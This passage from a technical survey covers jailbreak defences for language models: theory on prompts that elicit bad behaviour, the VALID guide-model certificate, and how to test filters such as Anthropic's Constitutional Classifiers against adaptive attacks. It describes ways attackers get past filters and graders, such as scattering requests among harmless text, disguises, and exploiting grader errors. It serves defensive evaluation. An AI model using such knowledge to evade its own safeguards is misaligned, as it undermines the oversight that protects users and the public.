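Experiments with Llama 2 models suggested values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/w) and 5 to 20 for d. If ln(1/w) is 20 and d is 10, the badly behaved part has a weight of about two in a billion, and for ε = 0.01 the formula gives a prompt of only 2.6 sentences.

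Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the negative side of a personality trait, as a stand-in for the badly behaved part of the model. They then prompted the original with text from the copy. The original's behaviour changed when the prompt reached roughly the three sentences they had estimated. Starting with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. The results fit the theory, but nobody can extract the actual badly behaved part of a model, if it has one.

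The theorem requires a part of the model that behaves badly after every prompt and keeps differing from the rest by at least d per sentence. The paper's abstract sounds broader because it states the result for any behaviour with a finite probability. That is a much weaker condition, since a model gives nearly every sentence some probability.

Wolf and colleagues analyze only models without control during generation, so the theorem doesn't show that a token-level filter must fail. If a filter completely removed the badly behaved part, w would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The theorem still gives a reason to expect prompts after which the model puts nearly all its probability on text that the filter should reject. After such prompts, rescaling the remaining probabilities magnifies a classifier's mistakes.

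A related theorem shows that generating n answers and picking the best-behaved one helps little, because the attacker only has to lengthen the prompt by ln(n)/d sentences. With d = 10, choosing among 1,000 answers adds 0.7 of a sentence. A filter that can reject all the candidates and refuse to answer does not have this weakness.

### A guide model that never receives the prompt

Emde and colleagues offer a guarantee that covers every prompt. They consider a company whose chatbot should discuss only one subject, such as medicine. A large model L writes the answers, and a much smaller guide model G, trained only on text about that subject, helps to vet them. (This G has nothing to do with the predictor G in Miyaoka and Inoue's equations.)

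Let L(y|x) be the probability that the large model writes the complete answer y to the prompt x. Let G(y) be the probability that the guide writes y without any prompt. Each is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Their method, VALID, releases an answer only if

L(y|x) ≤ c · G(y)

If the answer fails, the large model writes another, up to T times in total, and after that the system refuses. The chance that the system releases y is then at most

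T · c · G(y), for every prompt x

To prove this, fix a prompt x and an answer y. If L(y|x) is greater than c·G(y), the test always rejects y, so y is never released. Otherwise, each attempt that takes place produces y with probability L(y|x), which is at most c·G(y). Since there are at most T attempts, adding up their probabilities shows that the chance of releasing y is at most T·c·G(y).

The bound is the same for every prompt, because neither c nor G depends on the prompt. It holds even if the attacker knows the guide, the threshold and the number of attempts before writing the prompt.

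If G(y) is 10⁻¹⁵, c is 1,000 and T is five, the bound is 5 × 10⁻¹². A prompt that makes the large model write y nine times out of ten does not get y released, because 0.9 is far above c·G(y), which is 10⁻¹². Emde and colleagues explain that an attacker can get y released only with a prompt that makes y an unlikely answer.

For the same reason, the test protects the system against the prompts in the theorem by Wolf and colleagues. When such a prompt makes the large model likely to write a particular harmful text, it also makes the test reject that text.

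The output theorem by Ball and colleagues doesn't contradict the bound either. It covers filters that receive only the prompt and the answer, whereas VALID also uses the probability the model assigned to the answer. The constructed model has to choose its own random digits to hide a message. The defender can prevent this by sampling the tokens from the probabilities the model outputs. The model can then force a token only by giving it a probability close to one, which raises L(y|x) and counts against the answer.

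L(y|x) must be the probability that the running system actually produces y. If the service adjusts the probabilities before sampling, the test must use the adjusted ones. If the model always takes the most probable token, its answer has a true probability of one. The answer can then pass only if c·G(y) is at least one, and a bound that high does not limit the probability of y.

If the large model already has Miyaoka and Inoue's basic token-level filter, the builder can combine it with VALID by multiplying the rescaled probabilities of the chosen tokens. Their version that discards whole blocks is harder to combine with VALID, because a block's probability also depends on how often the filter rejects other blocks.

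### From one text to all harmful texts

The bound covers one exact wording at a time, but an attacker will usually accept any wording that serves the same purpose. If a text has 20 places where any of four words would work equally well, it has about 1.1 × 10¹² versions. A bound of 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability of each version adds up to about 110, which doesn't limit the chance of getting one of them, since a probability can't exceed 1.

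Emde and colleagues recognise that the sum over all forbidden texts matters, but consider it impossible to compute because there are too many texts and the set can't be defined precisely. They instead report a domain certificate, which is the largest bound for any text in a finite collection of off-topic answers. In their example, a service with ten requests per second that tolerates one such answer per year needs a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. This calculation covers only one text, and if the collection contains a million, the individual bounds may add up to one in a thousand per request, or about 300,000 answers a year.

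With a fixed c, the sum has a simple form:

P(harmful answer | x) ≤ T · c · G(harmful)

Here G(harmful) is the chance that the guide writes any harmful text. The guide receives no prompt, so an attacker can't change what it writes, and the defender can therefore estimate G(harmful) by sampling. If a million samples contain nothing harmful, we can be 95% confident that G(harmful) is below three in a million. With c = 100 and one attempt, the chance of a harmful answer is then below 0.03% for every prompt.

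This calculation goes beyond the paper and requires people to recognise harm from the answer alone. It doesn't cover replies like "Once a year", because the guide can't take the question into account.

A fixed c also limits how much a user can extract across conversations. The system's probability for an answer is at most T·c times the guide's, so an answer can convey on average at most log₂(T·c) + 1 bits that the guide lacks. The extra bit allows for what a refusal may reveal. With c = 1,000 and T = 1, the limit is about 11 bits. If a document contains 2,000 bits that the attacker can't guess, extracting all of them takes more than 180 conversations on average. The attack by assembly remains possible, but monitoring has more chances to detect it.

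### One budget for the answer or one for each token

These calculations need a fixed, fairly small c, which is hard to combine with useful answers. The large model receives the question, so it usually predicts the details of a good answer better than the guide does. The ratio between their probabilities grows with every token.

Emde and colleagues illustrate this with a good answer whose tokens are each twice as likely under L as under G, and an off-topic answer whose tokens are ten times as likely. With c = 1,000, the test would reject the good answer once it reached ten tokens, where the ratio is 1,024, but accept an off-topic answer of three tokens. They therefore let the threshold grow with the number of tokens N:

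c = 2^(kN)

Here k is an allowance in bits per token. If 2^k is between two and ten, the test separates these two kinds of answer at every length. The bound becomes

T · (2^k · g)^N

where g is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the guide gives to the answer's tokens. The bound shrinks with length only if g is below 2^(−k).

In the medical experiment, k = 5.35 best separated good answers from off-topic ones, so 2^k is about 41. For a 20-token text whose tokens have an average probability of one in 1,000 under the guide, the bound is about 10⁻²⁸. If the average is one in 30, the bound is above one and gives no guarantee.

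The same growth makes a token-by-token test weak. Suppose a filter allows a token only if the large model's probability for it is at most c times the guide's, and ends the answer otherwise. Multiplying these limits over n tokens gives

P(y | x) ≤ cⁿ · G(y)

If the guide's chance of writing something harmful is one in a million, a single test of the whole answer with c = 2 keeps the chance of harm at or below two in a million. The token-by-token test allows a factor of two at each token, so for n = 100 the total factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This puts the bound on the chance of harm at about 10²⁴, which is no restriction because a probability cannot exceed 1.

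Removing the forbidden tokens and rescaling the rest weakens the limit further. If the permitted tokens have total probability p, rescaling divides each of their probabilities by p, so a token that barely passed the test then exceeds its limit.

VALID's growing threshold has the same weakness, since with k = 1 it also reaches 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 tokens. Applying the same allowance to each token separately would be stricter, rejecting a good answer for one surprising word, but it wouldn't improve the worst-case bound.

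VALID tests the average instead, so a long harmless passage can offset a short harmful one. If 200 tokens use two bits each of a 5.35-bit allowance, they leave 670 bits unused. Another 20 tokens could then use nearly 39 bits each, enough to pass even if the guide gives each a probability of one in 500 billion. A builder who uses a growing threshold should therefore test shorter passages as well as the whole answer.

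A system can apply a whole-answer budget while the model writes by keeping a running total of log₂(L's probability / G's probability) for the tokens so far and stopping before it shows a token that would take the total above log₂ c. The chance that a user sees a particular opening is then at most c times the chance that the guide starts a text with it. Because users may already have read part of a failed answer, the system gets only one attempt. It also stops some answers that would have passed a check at the end, since later tokens can bring the total back down.

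### What the experiments found

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. The medical test used Llama-3-8B as the large model and a guide with 184 million parameters. They trained the guide from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, then on answers written by the large model. The off-topic texts were answers to general questions on subjects such as geography.

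When k was set so that the test rejected 10% of the good reference answers, at least 95% of the off-topic texts in each of the three settings had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

A low bound is less impressive for a long text, because any exact wording is improbable. Emde and colleagues therefore compared each bound with the large model's probability of writing the same text in reply to an ordinary prompt. For the medical chatbot, the median bound was lower by a factor of about 10²⁴. Results varied much more for off-topic answers that the large model had written itself. At the same 10% rejection rate, the median improvement was a factor of 10³³, but for about a tenth of these answers the bound was at least 10⁸ times higher than the ordinary probability, which made the certificate of little use for them.

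At k = 5.35, the test rejected 99% of the off-topic reference answers and only 1% of the good ones. Tightening the certificate so that every bound in the off-topic collection was at most 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of the good answers when only one attempt was allowed. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the rejection rate for k above two but made the bound five times weaker, which is often worthwhile.

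The table shows the effect on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge. A question counted as correct only if the large model chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer.

| Highest bound allowed for any off-topic test answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| no certificate | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The looser certificate cost about 9% of the correct answers, and the tighter one about 35%.

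A guide can be useful even if it would make a poor chatbot, because it only has to make permitted text much more likely than forbidden text. On an artificial character-sorting task, a model built like the guide produced valid answers 60% to 67% of the time, compared with more than 91% for the larger model. Size still helped up to a point. A medical guide with 27 million parameters did clearly worse than guides with 60 or 184 million.

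Short answers are harder to vet because the guide can't make a one-word reply such as "Yes" very improbable if that reply also occurs in permitted text. Emde and colleagues removed off-topic answers that could also have been medical, and they focused on answers of at least ten tokens when applying the method. A chatbot that gives brief replies would have weaker certificates than these results suggest. Training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer would help.

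### What each guarantee has to assume

Domain certification's main assumption is that the guide model gives harmful text a very low probability. It needs the token probabilities of both the guide and the main model, which a company that rents a model from someone else may not be able to get. It doesn't need equations for the model's layers or control authority, and it has no admissible set that an attacker can try to leave.

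| | Barrier on a safety score | Domain certification |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts covered | those with an admissible starting state | all |
| What the guarantee limits | the score at each step | the probability of each complete answer |
| What it assumes about the model | its state responds to the input as the theory predicts | its reported probabilities are the ones used for sampling |
| What must separate harm from safety | the classifier | the guide's probabilities |
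| How an attacker's prompt can affect that separation | it can change the text or vectors that the classifier rates | it cannot change the guide's probability for a given answer |

Keeping a model on topic is easier than keeping it safe within the topic. A medical guide will give instructions for tax fraud a very low probability, but it may give a dangerous dose almost the same probability as the correct one, since the two sentences can differ by a single digit. Emde and colleagues say their guides may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and they don't expect the method to align a model.

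A general assistant is harder still, because its guide would have to give ordinary writing on almost every subject a high probability, including chemistry, medicine and computer security, while giving harmful writing on the same subjects a very low one. Training the guide only on permitted text doesn't ensure this, because harmful and harmless texts on a subject share most of their words. For such an assistant, the bound still holds for every prompt, but it may be too high to rule out much harm.

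## Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

For most filters, claims of robustness depend on testing rather than mathematical proof. The defender should finish the filter before the attackers start testing it.

### Rules to settle before the test

The tester first writes down what the attacker knows and may change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with full access can read the model's weights and internal vectors and compute gradients. At the next level, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and their probabilities, and at the lowest level only the finished text.

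For a token-level filter, the tester should also state whether the attacker knows the threshold and the retention factor or decay function, and whether the attacker can write the opening of the answer, change the sampling settings, or send follow-up messages. This matters because an attacker with full access to a model with a steered first token can calculate how much control authority a prompt leaves the defender, while one who sees only text has to guess from which prompts get through.

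Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, however much effort that takes. Evaluation bodies often measure the effort, for example as the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safeguards for most requests on a subject. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, this took the institute's testers minutes for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system. The extra hours help a provider who can spot the attempts and close the account, but they help much less with an open model, which an attacker can study in private. A test should therefore report both the success rate and the effort.

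The tester next chooses the harmful requests, which should resemble what a real attacker would need. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that only four of the submitted jailbreaks got an answer to the hardest of ten requests, while more than 30 got an answer to the easiest. A short list can therefore make the same filter look strong or weak, depending on which requests it includes. The tester should also keep some requests hidden from the people who tune the filter.

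The grader is usually another language model that compares each answer with a checklist, and attackers can exploit its mistakes. The best submissions to Sharma and colleagues mostly did this, for example with very long answers that collected points through volume. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that in a later public trial the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one of the questions. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. People should also read a sample of the apparent failures, without knowing whether the filter was on. If a grader recognises only 80% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms, a measured success rate of 4% means a true rate of 5%.

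Finally, the tester sets how many tries an attacker gets per request and what feedback they receive between tries. Sharma and colleagues mostly allowed participants one resubmission after telling them which answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

### Measuring success three times

The tester first runs the attacks with the filter switched off, because a filter can look effective against attacks that would have failed anyway. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for somebody else. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence added to that model looked nearly perfect.

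The second measurement uses fixed attacks and the third uses adaptive ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls an attack static if it never uses the target's responses, even if a language model rewrites the prompt once. A dynamic attack queries the target repeatedly and adjusts to the results. It isn't necessarily adaptive in the sense needed here, because a generic search may not make use of how the filter works. PAIR, which Gu and colleagues used against their forced first token, is dynamic but wasn't designed for that filter.

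Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker knows the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that add protective wording to the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to more than 95%. Against BarrierSteer on Gemma-2-9B, it rose from zero to 53%.

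Defenders have found the same gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks had low success rates against several defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The size of this gap is uncertain. The fixed test had 420 cases, but the adaptive test had only 40 because of its cost, and those came from a subset chosen for its vulnerability. Even ignoring the selection, 20 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from 34% to 66%.

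Testing a filter on a fixed set of attacks overstates its robustness, partly because those attacks are ones that worked against earlier systems. Developers may also have trained the filter on the same attacks or similar ones. Even without these problems, a fixed test would overstate robustness because it samples only a few prompts, while an attacker can try many and keep the best.

Suppose a filter lets through one in 1,000 wordings of every harmful request. A fixed test with one wording for each of 80 requests has a 92% chance of finding no wording that gets through. An attacker who tries 1,000 independent wordings of a single request has a 63% chance of getting through.

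An adaptive test of a barrier filter needs a separate search for each thing that could fail. The four targets are prompts with an inadmissible start, prompts that shrink the control authority, texts with few permitted continuations, and harmful answers that the classifier scores as safe. Singh and colleagues' disturbance trials can't replace the second search, because they changed the defender's input instead of the prompt. The first three searches will miss any harm that the classifier doesn't recognise, and the fourth alone may miss a weakness in the control.

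A low success rate for an adaptive attack can also mean that the search was poor. In a few cases AutoDojo's adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, mainly against defences that were already weak. An attacker could have used either, so the tester should count a request as broken if any attack succeeded on it.

### Refusals and usefulness at the same setting

All the figures reported for a filter should come from the same setting. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance to attack is little evidence of how well a version that users would tolerate would resist. One way to compare filters fairly is to fix the refusal rate first. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real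 conversations, and then compared how well they stopped attacks.

An average over all traffic can hide a heavy burden on a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for harmless chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations. In June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the filter switched him to a less capable model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). The question soon worked normally, but the incident shows why tests need harmless requests on the subjects the filter watches. Filters that change tokens or vectors can also damage an answer without refusing, so their tests should include programming, mathematics and general knowledge.

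The model's remaining usefulness to the attacker is also worth measuring. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises that attackers use to an unrelated set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one of them and 32.3% with the other. An attack that gets past the filter but lowers accuracy this much is less dangerous than its success rate suggests. However, because the two disguises lowered accuracy by such different amounts, there may be another that lowers it less.

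### What to log at each token

The builder can't tell from a success rate what to repair, so the system should record the clearance, the control authority, the size of the correction, and the number of permitted tokens at every token. It should also record which tokens the user received.

How to fill in these entries depends on the filter. With a steered first token, each pass has many layers, so it is useful to record the lowest clearance in the pass, along with the authority and correction at the layer where it occurs. A filter that removes tokens has no vector correction to record, and its authority is the highest clearance that any candidate token would leave, minus the clearance that the rule requires. If this is negative, no candidate token satisfies the rule.

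| Cause of failure | Clearance | Authority | Correction | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadmissible start | negative or falling too fast before the first correction | may be normal | large from the start | often few from the start |
| Lost authority | positive at first, then falls below zero | shrinks before the fall | grows until it reaches its limit | not the cause |
| Dead end | still zero or more | best candidate falls short of the rule | no longer helps | drop to none, or to a few improbable ones |
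| Blind score | well above zero throughout | normal | small or none | many |

For example, a filter with a retention factor of 0.8 that considers the 1,000 most probable tokens can reach a dead end even though every step satisfied its rule. Over four logged tokens, the clearance is 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.22, while the number of permitted next tokens falls from 610 to 85, then nine, then zero. The text is still safe by the threshold, but the next token would have to leave a clearance of at least 0.176, and no candidate does.

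One failure often causes another, as when a loss of authority in one pass leaves text that starts the next pass in an inadmissible state. The tester should therefore classify a failure by its first abnormal entry and count later ones separately. Replaying the prompt with the same random draws and one change can confirm the diagnosis. For example, if the answer continues safely with a lower retention factor, the rule was too strict and safe continuations were still available.

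Software errors need their own category. One submission to Sharma and colleagues looked like a universal jailbreak until they found that the system had sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. In a log, this appears as a negative clearance followed by tokens that still reach the user. A test that runs the classifier on saved conversations would miss this kind of error, so the attackers need access to the complete system.

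Blind-score failures are the hardest to find, because every entry in the log looks normal. Finding them requires a second judge that doesn't rely on the filter's score. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses after release, in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

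The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both classifiers miss. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, the method would flag about 78 of them along with 10,000 harmless ones. That many false positives may be workable when choosing what to examine further, but it would be far too many to block.

### Classifiers that score an answer as it streams

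The best-documented filter in commercial use is Constitutional Classifiers, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A language model generates the filter's training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

In the 2025 design, one classifier screens the prompt and another monitors the answer. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. Because the system doesn't try to replace tokens, it can't get stuck with no safe token to choose, but a false alarm cuts off a harmless answer.

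The classifier first learns to match its estimate at each token to the label of the whole answer. Training then shifts gradually to the highest estimate so far, because a single high estimate is enough to stop the answer and a stop can't be undone.

For the first outside test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000. To succeed, a submission had to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a checklist as the answer from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) on the test. None of their 113 submissions answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six.

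Sharma and colleagues then built a version with far fewer refusals. It cut the success rate of about 10,000 fixed attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In a public trial of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025, four participants got the model to answer all eight chemical-weapons questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Nobody managed this in the first five days, and all four did it in the next two. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got at least one question answered, and they spent a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Some things were easier for attackers than they would be in real life, since they got immediate feedback from the grader on whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't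 update the classifiers during the trial.

Later tests showed that attackers could exploit the filter because one classifier read only the prompt and the other only the answer. They could scatter a request among harmless text or have the model answer in terms that made sense only next to the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' impossibility theorem also concerns a filter that judges the answer alone.

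Cunningham and colleagues closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so they put a cheap test in front of it. In the final system, a linear probe on the model's own internal vectors scores every conversation as the model writes. Only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a separate classifier, and the final score is

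0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Like BarrierSteer's barriers, the probe learns from labels on finished answers, so ordinary training would push its harm score towards one half for any opening that harmful and harmless answers share. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and give most of the training weight to the places where it is highest. The probe can then rate a shared opening as harmless without a large penalty. The averaging also prevents one odd token from stopping an answer.

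The table compares four versions. A serious find is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Compute is shown relative to the first row.

| System | Attempts | Serious finds | Finds per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
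| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in compute is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few finds. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of their 14 combined finds was against the last system. The attempts also aren't independent, since one person may make thousands with the same idea. The questions and rewards changed between tests as well.

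Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the drop is about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the earlier design, which refused 0.073%.

The final version went through an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but participants in the reward programme also found none for the two-stage version, and experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, a few weeks after the paper appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

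These results are one reason to keep testing after release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a permanent programme that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. The company also runs a separate round of attacks on the new version before a significant change to the classifiers. The institute's testers have worked with Anthropic on the classifiers too, and Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that they reported a number of attacks and helped fix them.

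### What zero failures can prove

Suppose that a tester makes one attempt on each of 80 independent requests and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁸⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't exclude at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

If no request succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate is roughly three divided by the number of requests. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 independent requests without a success. If the grader recognises only 80% of harmful answers, the limit for 80 requests rises to about 4.6%.

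Running ten versions of each attack on the same 80 requests produces 800 attempts, but these may not provide much more evidence than 80 would. If the ten versions always succeed or fail together, they provide no more. The limit also applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test, so BarrierSteer's perfect result on 80 requests didn't rule out its 53% result under a different attack.

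An attacker who fails can usually try again, and independent tries add up in the same way as independent failures at each token. With a success rate of p per try, the chance of at least one success in m tries is

1 − (1 − p)^m

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 31% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

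A perfect score on 80 requests is therefore compatible with a filter that nearly always gives way within 100 tries.

As with tokens, real tries are rarely independent. If 10% of requests succeed 37% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 3.7% per try, but 100 tries break only the vulnerable 10%. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise the success rate as the tries go on. The formula can't be used to tell which effect is stronger, so the tester should make the full number of tries on every request and report the share broken after one, ten and 100.

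### The evidence that each claim needs

Claims about filters are often vaguer than the tests behind them. In a 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says its deployment standard requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" certain dangerous abilities. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know how many hours count as persistent and what the attackers were allowed to do. *AI Security Leaderboard* is more exact, describing its own standard as only a minimal level of resilience to static attacks.

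| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Certified" | A proof, with its assumptions checked on the running system; the prompts it covers and the share of ordinary prompts among them; whether it limits harm or only a score |
| "Robust to known attacks" | Success rates with and without the filter on named attacks, some of them kept out of its training; the number of independent requests; over-refusal and usefulness at the same setting |
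| "Robust to adaptive attacks" | All the evidence in the row above, plus attacks designed for the finished filter, preferably by outsiders; their access, time and number of tries; the causes of any failures; the version tested and the date |
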